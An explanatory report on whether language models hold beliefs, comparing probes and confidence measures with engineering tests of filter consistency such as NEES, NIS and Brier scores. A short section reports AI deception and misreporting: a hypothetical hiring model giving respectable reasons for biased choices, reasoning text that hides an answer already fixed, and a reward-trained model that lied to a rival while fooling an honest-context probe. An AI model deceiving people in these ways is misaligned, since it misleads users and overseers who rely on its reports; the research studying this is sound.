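# When a Language Model Can Be Said to Believe Something: The Standards of State Estimation

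## Belief in state estimation and in language models

State estimation is the branch of engineering that infers quantities nobody can measure directly. A radar tracking program infers an aircraft's position and velocity from noisy echoes, and a robot's software infers the robot's position from camera images and a count of wheel turns. These programs, called estimators or filters, keep probabilities for the possible answers and revise them as evidence comes in. Engineers call those probabilities the program's *belief*, and they have exact tests for whether to trust a belief.

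Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text. Yet researchers who look inside them often report finding "beliefs" about whether a sentence is true, which answer the model will give, or where an agent is in a maze. The word may not mean the same thing here as it does in state estimation, where it is easier to define.

### Predicting and updating

The *hidden state* is what the estimator has to infer, such as an aircraft's position or whether a door is open. An *observation* is evidence that depends on the hidden state but does not reveal it with certainty. *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun et al., 2005) defines a robot's belief as a probability distribution over the possible states, given all measurements and actions so far.

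An estimator starts with a probability for each state, and these probabilities are its *prior*. When an observation arrives, the *likelihood* of a state is the probability of getting that observation if that state were the true one. The estimator multiplies each state's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*, which is the estimator's belief after the evidence.

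The world also changes between observations, so a filter alternates two steps. It *predicts*, carrying the old belief forward through whatever changes the state may have undergone, and then it *updates* on the new observation. For a finite set of states, write b(s) for the current probability of state s, P(s | r) for the probability that the world moves from state r to state s in one step, and P(o | s) for the likelihood of observation o. Then:

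Predict: b⁻(s) = Σᵣ P(s | r) · b(r)

Update: b⁺(s) = P(o | s) · b⁻(s) / Σᵣ P(o | r) · b⁻(r)

The sums run over all states r. The new b⁺ becomes the b of the next round.

For example, a machine in a sealed casing may be either sound or faulty. The current belief gives a probability of 0.8 that it is sound. In each step the machine keeps its condition with probability 0.9, so a sound machine may break and a faulty one may recover, perhaps by resetting itself. The predicted probability that the machine is sound after one step is the probability that it was sound and stayed sound, plus the probability that it was faulty and recovered: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The belief has fallen slightly without any new evidence, because the machine may have changed during the step.

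Now an alarm goes off. The probability of an alarm is 0.1 when the machine is sound and 0.7 when it is faulty. The filter multiplies each probability by its prior belief in that state, which gives 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.074 for sound and 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.182 for faulty. These sum to 0.256, the probability the filter had assigned to an alarm beforehand. The belief that the machine is sound therefore falls from 0.74 to 0.074 / 0.256, or about 0.29.

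In the next round, prediction moves the belief in "sound" from 0.29 back up to 0.33. If the alarm sounds again, the belief drops to about 0.07; if it stays silent, the belief climbs to about 0.60. The filter needs no record of the earlier alarm, since 0.29 already includes everything the alarm showed. This depends on an assumption that Thrun et al. call completeness: once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to predictions of the future. The assumption fails if a stuck relay keeps the alarm ringing. The second ring is then no evidence at all, but the formula still gives it full weight.

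### Degrees of belief and yes-or-no belief

In everyday speech, a person either believes that the machine is broken or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls this qualitative belief, or full belief, and distinguishes it from quantitative belief, which comes in degrees. The Lockean thesis is a popular way to connect the two. As an earlier version of the entry states it, one should believe a proposition if and only if one's degree of belief in it exceeds a certain threshold.

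With a threshold of 0.9, the machine's operator believes nothing about its condition after one alarm, when the probability of a fault is 0.71, and believes it is faulty after two, when the probability is 0.93. Using a threshold is convenient but loses information, because the operator's belief is the same at 0.93 as at 0.9999, even though the right action can differ.

Thrun et al. give the example of a robot at a door. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the door is open, and a reading of "open" from its unreliable camera raises this to 0.75. It then pushes the door, gets the same reading again and reaches 0.983. Thrun et al. warn against accepting at that point that the door is open and driving on, because the remaining 0.017 matters whenever a mistake would have serious consequences. Their comparison is an autopilot with a 0.983 chance of not crashing. An engineer's belief is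 therefore the whole distribution, and acceptance is a later decision that depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the probabilities.

### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the phrase "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, through a mechanism called attention, and also transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into *output probabilities*, one for every token that might come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana"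 a low one. To write text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the model again.

The model's *activations* are the intermediate vectors it computes. The *residual stream* is the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Most researchers look for beliefs there.

The term "hidden state" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Machine-learning papers routinely call activations "hidden states", as Herrmann and Levinstein do. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in the engineer's sense, for the unseen states of the process that generated the text. In this report, "hidden state" always refers to something outside the network, the game or the text-generating process, and a vector inside the network is always called an activation.

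A *probe* is a small separate model that reads a quantity from a language model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs sentences known to be true or false through the language model and records the activation vector a at some layer and token. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant c so that the score w·a + c is high for true sentences and low for false ones. A standard squashing function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher tests the probe on sentences kept out of the fitting to see whether it learned anything general. This probe is *linear* because its score is a weighted sum plus a constant. Reading a whole posterior takes one such sum per hidden state. Shai and colleagues, for example, fit a linear map from a 64-number residual stream to the probabilities of three states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from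 a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

A probe's success is easy to overinterpret because the activations it is given contain a lot of information about the prompt, including its wording. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its sampled answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes began to work very early in the network. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the probes at that layer did no better than a simple classifier that used only which words the question contained.

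A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to read a model's eventual answer from its activations partway through its written reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, but probes that pooled the activations of many tokens succeeded, so the activations did contain the information.

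A probe's output can be used as a distribution or as a verdict, as in the robot's case. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a probe that gives each sentence a probability of being true, false or neither, and counts a sentence as believed when "true" is the most probable of the three. The largest of three probabilities can be barely above one third, so a sentence may count as believed even when the probe gives it less than an even chance of being true. The robot's designers would want a much higher probability before acting on an estimate.

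### Three readings of one model

A language model's "belief" can mean three different things. The *stated belief* is the answer the model outputs when asked for its opinion or confidence. The *output probability* is the probability it assigns to a next token or to a whole answer. The *decoded belief* is what a probe reads from the activations. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses "belief" for token probabilities, and finds that they differ from the choice probabilities a model states, while Boppana and colleagues use it for what their probes decode.

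*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the readings differ. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Output probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe's probability that it is correct |
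|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (counted as right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Left to write an answer, the model will most likely produce "BMW". Asked to check the candidates one at a time, it will almost always affirm all four. The probe ranks both Volvo answers above both BMW answers. (The middle column is a hybrid: the question asks for an opinion, and the number is the output probability of the reply "True". Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking for numerical scores outright and got poor results.)

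None of these columns is a posterior over manufacturers. Volvo Buses and BMW Group cannot both have made the bus, so giving each a probability of 0.98 breaks the rules of probability. The output probabilities belong to a proper distribution over strings of text, but that distribution divides probability between "BMW" and "BMW Group", which name the same maker. The probe scores each answer separately, and its highest score is below one half.

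The Volvo question is a single case, picked for illustration, but the measures also disagree in larger samples, at least in smaller models. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and then asked it to answer again. On average, its stated confidence fell by 0.10, the likelihood of its answer rose by 0.14, and the output of a probe fitted on the first round of answers rose by 0.15, while accuracy hardly changed. Other models did not show this exact pattern, but their measures disagreed too. Tran concludes that such measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence.

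Stated confidence looks like the weakest of these measures in a study by Ghosh and colleagues, who tested five models from the Qwen2.5 family. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so passing made sense only when the chance of being right was below two thirds. The three formats barely correlated. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet the model chose to pass in about a quarter of those cases.

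These were all fairly small models, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have evidence that the gap between what models state and how they choose narrows with capability. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social-science experiments) and asked about each case in 16 ways, some calling for a probability and some for a decision. From part of the replies they inferred a single number per case, a supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining replies correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and a plainly stated probability was a fairly good measure of the inferred belief. Weaker models did much worse. So the gap may be modest for strong models. However, Smolin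 and Wilder used only the models' outputs, so their comparison doesn't include the decoded belief.

### What the engineer's standard asks

The filter's 0.29 can be checked in ways that what we call a "belief" usually can't. Over many alarms like that one, the machine should turn out to be sound about 29 percent of the time. The number should fall by the right amount after another alarm and rise by the right amount when there is none. For quantities such as position, engineers use two statistics, NEES and NIS, to check that a filter's errors are as large as it predicts. High probe accuracy doesn't show that anything inside a language model has these properties, because a probe can be right nine times in ten and still attach meaningless probabilities to its answers.

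Accurate decoding also does not establish that the model uses the information. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe three failures in which an agent in a text maze correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but chose that direction anyway. Philosophers who write about belief in language models tend to require both accuracy and a link to action.

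The question of belief matters in practice because models may misreport what they know. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them on the basis of race or gender, and gives respectable reasons for its choices. A milder form of misreporting already happens in ordinary use. Boppana and colleagues found that in two large reasoning models, on easier questions, the final answer could be read from the activations well before the written reasoning revealed it.

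If the text cannot be relied on, the obvious substitute is to read the model's activations, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a reading can also be badly wrong. One model in its experiments learned, through reward, to tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, and it gave the rival a false answer in every trial evaluated. A linear probe fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts separated the two values of the true bit perfectly, while a probe fitted only on honest contexts got them almost exactly backwards. In honest contexts the true bit and the answer the task calls for are the same, and the second probe had learned to detect the answer.

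## How engineers test an estimator's reported uncertainty

An estimate that may be wrong is still useful if it comes with a reliable figure for how wrong it may be. Satellite operators have to decide whether debris will pass close enough to justify moving a satellite. They can miss real dangers if the tracking filter reports too little uncertainty, or use fuel and working hours on false ones if it reports too much. Space engineers use the term covariance realism for how well a filter's reported uncertainty matches its actual errors. NASA's *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic* describes how engineers tuned a filter for two satellites, Aqua and Aura, by comparing the errors it made with the errors it predicted.

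### One step of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard estimator for continuous quantities such as position or temperature. It runs the same cycle of predicting and updating as the filter for the sealed machine, but its belief is always a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The mean of this distribution is the filter's best estimate, and the variance is the expected squared error. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of an error.

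Suppose a filter tracks an object's position along a line. Its prediction has a mean of 10 meters and a variance of 4 square meters, so an error of about 2 meters would be normal. A sensor whose noise has the same variance then reads 13 meters. The *innovation*, the reading minus the prediction, is 3 meters.

Both the prediction and the sensor contribute to that difference. Their errors are independent, so the variances add, and the predicted variance of the innovation is 4 + 4 = 8. The filter's own prediction accounts for half of this. That share, 0.5, is the *gain*, and the filter moves its estimate by that fraction of the innovation, from 10 to 11.5. The variance falls from 4 to 2. With m⁻ and P⁻ for the predicted mean and variance, z for the reading and R for the variance of the sensor noise, the step is:

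Innovation: ν = z − m⁻

Innovation variance: S = P⁻ + R

Gain: K = P⁻ / S

New mean: m⁺ = m⁻ + K·ν

New variance: P⁺ = (1 − K)·P⁻

If the object's random drift then adds a variance of 2, the filter's variance returns to 4 before the next reading. It continues to alternate between 4 before each reading and 2 after it.

The value of the reading, 13, affected the mean but not the variance. If the sensor had read 40, the mean would have jumped to 25 and the variance would still have fallen to 2. A Kalman filter computes its uncertainty from the noise levels that its designers assumed, and a wildly wrong prediction doesn't raise it, so engineers need a separate check. The simplest is to divide the squared innovation by its predicted variance, which gives the *normalized innovation squared*, or NIS. For the reading of 13, the NIS is 9/8, or about 1.1, which is unremarkable. For a reading of 40,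 it would be 900/8, or 112.5, and something would be badly wrong with the sensor or the model.

### Consistency

A filter is *consistent* if its errors average zero and are as large as its reported uncertainty implies. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) also requires the innovations to follow a bell curve with the predicted variance and to be uncorrelated from one step to the next. The Kalman equations guarantee these properties when the designers' model of the object and the sensor is exactly right. In practice, the designers have to guess the noise levels, and the tests show whether they guessed well.

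Statisticians use "consistent" differently, for an estimate that converges on the true value as data accumulate. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) points out that this definition doesn't suit a moving object, because the true value keeps changing.

In the position example, suppose the sensor's noise variance is 10 instead of the 4 its designers assumed. The filter still gives each reading half the weight, so its actual error variance after each reading settles at 4, but it still reports 2. Engineers call such a filter *optimistic*, or overconfident. If the noise variance is 1, the actual error variance settles at 1 while the filter still reports 2, and engineers call the filter *pessimistic*.

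Engineers sometimes accept an estimator that overstates its uncertainty, because overstating it is often safer than understating it. Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024), in *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*, call an estimator credible if its reported uncertainty equals the true uncertainty, and conservative if the reported uncertainty is at least as large as the true one in every direction. A ship's navigator can use a conservative estimator unless the region of possible positions it reports is too large to steer by.

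### NEES, NIS and the acceptance band

The *normalized estimation error squared*, or NEES, does for the estimate what NIS does for the prediction of the next reading. For a single quantity it is the squared error divided by the reported variance. Most filters track several quantities at once, such as position and velocity, and report a covariance matrix P, which holds the variance of each error and the degree to which the errors go together. With x for the true state, x̂ for the estimate, ν for the vector of innovations and S for its predicted covariance matrix, the general formulas are:

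NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

The inverse matrices do the dividing. They scale an error in each direction by the uncertainty reported for that direction.

If a consistent filter has Gaussian errors, both statistics follow a *chi-squared distribution*. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of n numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For NEES, n is the number of quantities in the state, and for NIS it is the number of quantities measured. Each statistic should average n, which is 1 for a single quantity.

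One NEES value is weak evidence, because a filter that tracks one quantity and reports its uncertainty correctly will still exceed 3.84 by chance in one case out of twenty. Engineers therefore simulate the object and the sensor many times with fresh noise, run the filter each time, and average the NEES over the runs. For 50 runs of such a filter, the sum of the NEES values follows a chi-squared distribution with n = 50 and has a 95 percent probability of falling between 32.4 and 71.4. Dividing by 50 gives an acceptance band for the average NEES of about 0.65 to 1.43. The optimistic filter in the example has an expected NEES of 4/2 = 2, and the pessimistic one has 1/2 = 0.5, so both should usually fail.

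A filter whose errors are typically 10 percent larger than reported has an expected NEES of 1.21, and with 50 runs the band is wide enough that the filter will probably pass. With 1,000 runs the band narrows to between 0.91 and 1.09, and the same filter will almost certainly fail. With 10 runs the band stretches from 0.32 to 2.05, so a pass is very weak evidence that the reported uncertainty is accurate.

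The average also penalizes understated variance more than overstated variance. Reporting a quarter of the true variance gives an average of 4, which is 3 above the target of 1, while reporting four times the true variance gives 0.25, which is only 0.75 below it. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) describes a common remedy, which is to divide the average by its target and use the absolute value of the logarithm, so that understating and overstating the variance by the same factor count equally.

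A high average can be a sign of bias as well as of a reported variance that is too small. The robot navigation paper *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (Pavlasek, Walsh and Forbes, 2021) divides the average NIS by the number of measured quantities, so that the target is 1, and treats a higher value as a sign of either optimism or significant bias. But a biased filter can also have a normal NEES. If its estimate is always exactly 1.41 meters too low and it reports a variance of 2, its NEES is about 1 in every run, and only checking whether the errors average zero reveals the bias.

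### What NIS can miss

To compute NEES, an engineer has to know the true state, which usually requires a simulation or a second, much better instrument. An engineer can compute NIS from just the observations and the filter's predictions of them, so the test can be done while the aircraft is in the air. But a live flight happens only once, so there aren't many runs to average over. An established remedy is to average over time instead, assuming that one long run shows the same variety as many short ones. Griebel and colleagues use this remedy as the baseline for their own method.

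NIS can miss an error in the state estimate because it tests only the filter's predictions of the observations. Suppose the sensor in the position example always reads 5 meters too high. The filter settles on an estimate that is 5 meters too high and predicts each further reading correctly, apart from noise, so its NIS averages 1. But its average squared error is 25 + 2 = 27, so its NEES is 13.5. More data from the same sensor will not reveal the problem.

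Averages can also hide other faults. For their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues simulated a filter tracking a particle in a plane. They set the filter's noise levels too low on one axis and much too high on the other, including a sensor noise of 0.294 where the true value was 0.1. The average NIS over 100 runs was still 2, the target for two measured quantities, because the filter understated its uncertainty on one axis and overstated it on the other, and the two errors cancelled. The spread of the NIS values differed from the correct filter's, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking the spread too.

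Forsling and colleagues give an example that is harder to spot. The errors in two coordinates have variances of 8 and 2, and the filter reports both correctly. The errors are also correlated, with a covariance of 1, but the filter reports a covariance of zero. The average NEES is 2, as it should be, and the distribution of values looks right by eye. Yet the true variance is 25 percent larger than reported in one direction and 25 percent smaller in another. So a good average score for a belief about several things at once does not show that the whole distribution is right.

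The test result also depends on which readings are scored. Tracking systems commonly discard any reading too far from the prediction, on the assumption that it came from a bird or a reflection. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the effect on a filter that is exactly right. With two measured quantities and a cutoff that should keep 95 percent of genuine readings, the average NIS of the readings kept is 1.685 instead of 2, only because the largest innovations have been discarded.

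An automatic tuning routine that aims for 2 will then lower the assumed sensor noise. In Or's simulations, the assumed noise ended at about 80 percent of the true value, and the average NEES rose to 4.96, though the correct value is 4. A researcher who drops a language model's odd or unreadable answers before scoring the rest could make a similar mistake.

### Innovations over time

A consistent filter's innovations should also be *white*, meaning that earlier ones don't help predict later ones. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) explains that if the filter has extracted all the information in the data, only noise remains. If one innovation helps predict the next, the filter has left some information unused. The corresponding requirement for beliefs is that today's belief should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is called the martingale property.

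To test for whiteness, engineers compute the correlation between innovations that lie τ steps apart. For K innovations of a single quantity:

ρ(τ) = Σₖ νₖ·νₖ₊τ / Σₖ νₖ²

For a white sequence, about 95 percent of these correlations should lie within ±1.96/√K. Their sign helps with the diagnosis. In the position example, when the sensor noise has a variance of 10, neighboring innovations have a correlation of −0.125, because the filter moves its estimate to fit the noise and then has to move it back. When the variance is 1, the correlation is +0.25, because the filter corrects only part of each error and the rest appears again at the next reading.

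*Optimal state estimation for cavity optomechanical systems* (2015) reports laboratory tests of this kind on a small mechanical oscillator monitored with laser light. The innovations averaged close to zero and followed a bell curve. Their power spectrum, which should be flat for white noise, fell outside the 95 percent region at the frequencies of two features of the device that the filter's model omitted.

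A filter can fail this test and still be accurate. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) applied a filter to simulated data modeled on the third wave of Covid-19 in Italy. With 130 innovations, the limit for correlations between them was 0.172. For the number of vaccinated people, the largest correlation was 0.51, a clear failure, although the estimate was off by only 0.07 percent. The filter took its vaccination rates from a smooth curve, and the small mismatch between the curve and the data lasted from day to day. For deaths, the largest correlation was 0.18, which is little evidence of a problem because the test covered 30 time gaps and one or two of them should cross the limit by chance.

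### Yes-or-no and categorical beliefs

Most of the beliefs that researchers look for in language models are about whether a statement is true or which of several answers is right. The tests carry over. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability the system gave it. If p is right, the variance of y is p(1 − p), so the counterpart of NEES is

(y − p)² / (p(1 − p))

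and it should average 1. The formula simplifies to (1 − p)/p when the event happens and p/(1 − p) when it doesn't. A system that gives a probability of 0.99 therefore scores about 0.01 each time it is right and 99 each time it is wrong. If it is right 90 percent of the time, its average is about 9.9.

For beliefs with more than two possible answers, it is easier to use *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the correct answer. The *entropy* of a distribution, −Σ p·ln p, is the average surprise to expect if its probabilities are right, in which case surprise minus entropy averages zero. A positive average means that outcomes were more surprising than the belief implied, so the system was overconfident.

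For a Gaussian belief about one quantity, the average of surprise minus entropy equals (average NEES − 1)/2, so comparing surprise with entropy is another form of the engineers' test. The table shows both measures for yes-or-no beliefs, using natural logarithms.

| Probability given | How often the event happens | Average ratio | Average surprise minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 1 | 0 |
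| 0.99 | 90% | 9.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness in both tests. At a probability of 0.5, either outcome gives a ratio of 1 and the same surprise, so a system that always answers 0.5 passes whatever happens. A system that always splits its probability evenly over three or more answers also passes the surprise test whatever happens.

The ratio is also very noisy for extreme probabilities. A calibrated system that answers 0.99 a hundred times will make no mistakes with a probability of 37 percent, one mistake with a probability of 37 percent and two with a probability of 18 percent. Its average ratio will then be about 0.01, 1 or 2. A test that the statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 1986 avoids this problem by comparing totals instead of averaging ratios. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) derives it from the *Brier score*,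 the mean of (y − p)². For calibrated probabilities the Brier score should equal the mean of p(1 − p), apart from chance. Spiegelhalter's statistic is the gap between the two, divided by the standard deviation that chance would give it:

z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √( Σ (1 − 2p)²·p(1 − p) )

If the probabilities are calibrated and there are a reasonable number of cases, z should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. A system that reports a probability of 0.99 a hundred times and is wrong ten times gets a z of about 9.

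*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied the test to forecasts of whether repeated experiments would again find a significant result. All four forecasting methods failed for 73 psychology experiments, with z between 5.2 and 10.0. One of the same methods had a z of 0.2 for 31 studies in experimental philosophy, so its calibration there evidently didn't carry over to psychology.

The test can also miss a bias, as NEES can. Suppose a system gives half of its questions a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, when the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.4. Every probability is too low by 0.1, yet the average ratio is exactly 1 and the expected z is 0, because the contributions of the two halves cancel. The average of y − p is 0.1, which reveals the bias. Because contributions can cancel across probability levels, it helps to check each level separately.

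Each of these measures has two versions. If y is the hidden state, such as whether the machine is faulty, the measure corresponds to NEES, and computing it requires knowing the true state. If y is the next observation, such as whether the alarm rings, the measure corresponds to NIS.

In the example of the alarm with a stuck relay, the ratio for the observations is very different from the ratio for the hidden state. The filter takes every ring as evidence and soon gives a fault a probability of 0.98. Since it assumes that a faulty machine sounds the alarm only 70 percent of the time, it never gives the next ring a probability above about 0.63. But the alarm rings every time, so the ratio for the observations is 0.37/0.63, or about 0.6, which looks like underconfidence. The machine is in fact working properly half the time, and the ratio for the hidden state averages about 27, which shows overconfidence.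 The only clue to the cause is that the innovations all have the same sign.

For a language model, the next token is the observation and the output probabilities are the prediction. The NIS version of the test therefore requires no knowledge of hidden states and works on any text the model did not write itself. On text sampled from the model's own output probabilities, surprise minus entropy averages zero by construction, however bad the model's beliefs about the world are.

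### Consistent and useless

Suppose an object's position is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and the object then stays still. A filter that ignores every reading and always reports a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 is consistent. Its errors average zero, its average squared error is 4, and its average NEES is 1. A Kalman filter that has used ten readings has a variance of 0.36, but its average NEES is also 1, so the test doesn't distinguish the two filters.

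The average NIS is 1 for both filters, so it can't distinguish them either. A whiteness test can, at least here. If the object lies at 13, the readings are consistently about 3 meters above the useless filter's prediction, and across many such objects the correlation between any two of its innovations is 0.5. But that test needs repeated readings of a state that lasts. If every object gets only one reading, the useless filter passes every test. A set of unrelated quiz questions also provides only one reading of each state, as do many of the data sets on which researchers test probes.

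For yes-or-no beliefs, the useless filter corresponds to a forecast that always equals the base rate. If 70 percent of the statements in a data set are true, a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.7 is calibrated and knows nothing about any of them. *Weighted Brier Score* sets out a standard decomposition that makes the problem visible:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

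Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities given and the observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how far the frequencies in different groups of forecasts lie from the overall base rate, and uncertainty depends only on that base rate. The constant forecast of 0.7 has a miscalibration of 0, a discrimination of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. If a probe instead assigns a probability of 0.95 to half of the statements and 0.45 to the other half, and both match the observed frequencies, its miscalibration is also 0. But its discrimination is 0.0625, so its Brier score falls to 0.1475.

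A low Brier score doesn't prove calibration either, because the score depends heavily on how predictable the events are, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a system that always gives it a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.01. A forecaster that correctly gives heads a probability of one half on every toss of a fair coin has a score of 0.25. Yet the first system is wrong about how often the event happens, and its surprisal is infinite whenever the event occurs.

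Average surprise, without subtracting the entropy, measures consistency and accuracy together. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) gives the formula for Gaussian beliefs about one quantity. If e is the error and P is the reported variance, average surprise is half the sum of the average of e²/P (the NEES), the average of ln P, and the constant ln 2π. Reporting a huge variance lowers the first term but raises the second, so a filter can no longer score well just by inflating its uncertainty. Two consistent filters with variances of 4 and 2 both have a NEES of 1, but the second has an average surprise 0.35 lower. A single score can't show whether consistency or accuracy is lacking, so it is better to report the two separately.

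Walsh (2024), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, tested the reported uncertainty of a filter designed for the US Navy to handle sensors that sometimes give wild readings. When the simulated noise was ordinary, the new filter made clearly larger errors than a standard Kalman filter, but its reported uncertainty matched its errors nearly as well. It understated them early on, then reported their size correctly. A rival design also made larger errors than the standard filter, and its reported uncertainty was too small. Walsh left out any run in which one of the filters lost its target, so the averages describe only the runs that went reasonably well.

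An estimate can also be accurate because it started near the right value, not because of the evidence. The epidemic filter observed only hospital patients, deaths and vaccinations, which contain almost no information about recoveries. It still estimated the number of recovered people to within about 1.5 percent, which looks as good as its estimate for hospital patients, because the researchers had started it within about 2 percent of the right value.

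The other estimates started up to 20 percent off. The estimate of hospital patients became accurate within five days, and the estimate of people exposed to the virus took about 80. An equally large error in the number of recovered people would have persisted for all 150 days.

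## Whether a good estimate is enough for belief

Suppose researchers find activations in a language model that follow some hidden state closely. The uncertainty they decode matches the errors, and the decoded estimate changes correctly when new text arrives. One could argue that the model then has something like a belief about that state:

1. Beliefs carry information about the world, and they come in degrees.
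2. Estimation theory supplies tests of whether the content and the uncertainty of such a state are right.
3. So a state that passes the tests is belief-like.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises without the further assumption that anything which carries information well enough is a belief, or close to one. Something can meet a standard for good beliefs without being a belief, just as a piece of broken glass can be as sharp as a good knife without being a knife. The argument is still attractive because it turns a philosophical question into one that engineers know how to answer.

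### What the premises assume

Beliefs clearly carry information about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world, including this one. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is so only if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state make it more probable, and probes can test this weaker version. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

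*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that things without beliefs also carry information, as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) also raises doubts about whether models have degrees of belief. If a probe can predict which sentences are true, the activations contain information about truth. But when the probe reports 0.8 for a claim, that number may not correspond to anything in the activations that works as the model's degree of confidence.

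Calling an estimate right or wrong also assumes that it is supposed to match something. A radar filter's designers decide what that is, but it is less clear for a brain or a trained network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog's brain state that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function and say that if evolution selected the state for detecting flies, it is wrong when a bee causes it.

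Hofweber and colleagues use a similar idea to deny that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs. They argue that truth is belief's own standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake that someone who only imagines it does not. A text predictor's internal states only have to help predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that best. The states could gain a new standard if later training rewarded truthful answers, if the model had a camera, or if its training text were selected for truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can only reward what they think is true.

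This objection may apply to humans too. Herrmann and Levinstein answer skeptics who say that a language model only predicts text by noting that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth, at least in some areas. If the selection process alone set the standard, a human belief would be correct whenever it led to more children. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that perception has the function of being accurate because accuracy helped our ancestors. But then a state inside a text predictor could acquire the same function if its accuracy helps with prediction.

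An engineer can compute the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) without settling whether a good estimate is enough for belief, because it needs only an estimate, a variance and a true value. A pass shows that the activations support an accurate estimate with the right uncertainty. A failure could mean that the state is a poor estimate of the quantity tested or a good estimate of a different one. Researchers therefore also need a formal condition for reading a machine's state as a posterior about a particular quantity.

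### People who ignore base rates

The estimation standard may be too strict. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would give about one true positive and 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of being ill. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is may put the chance at 95 percent. A filter that made errors like this would fail any test of consistency, but the person still believes they are probably ill.

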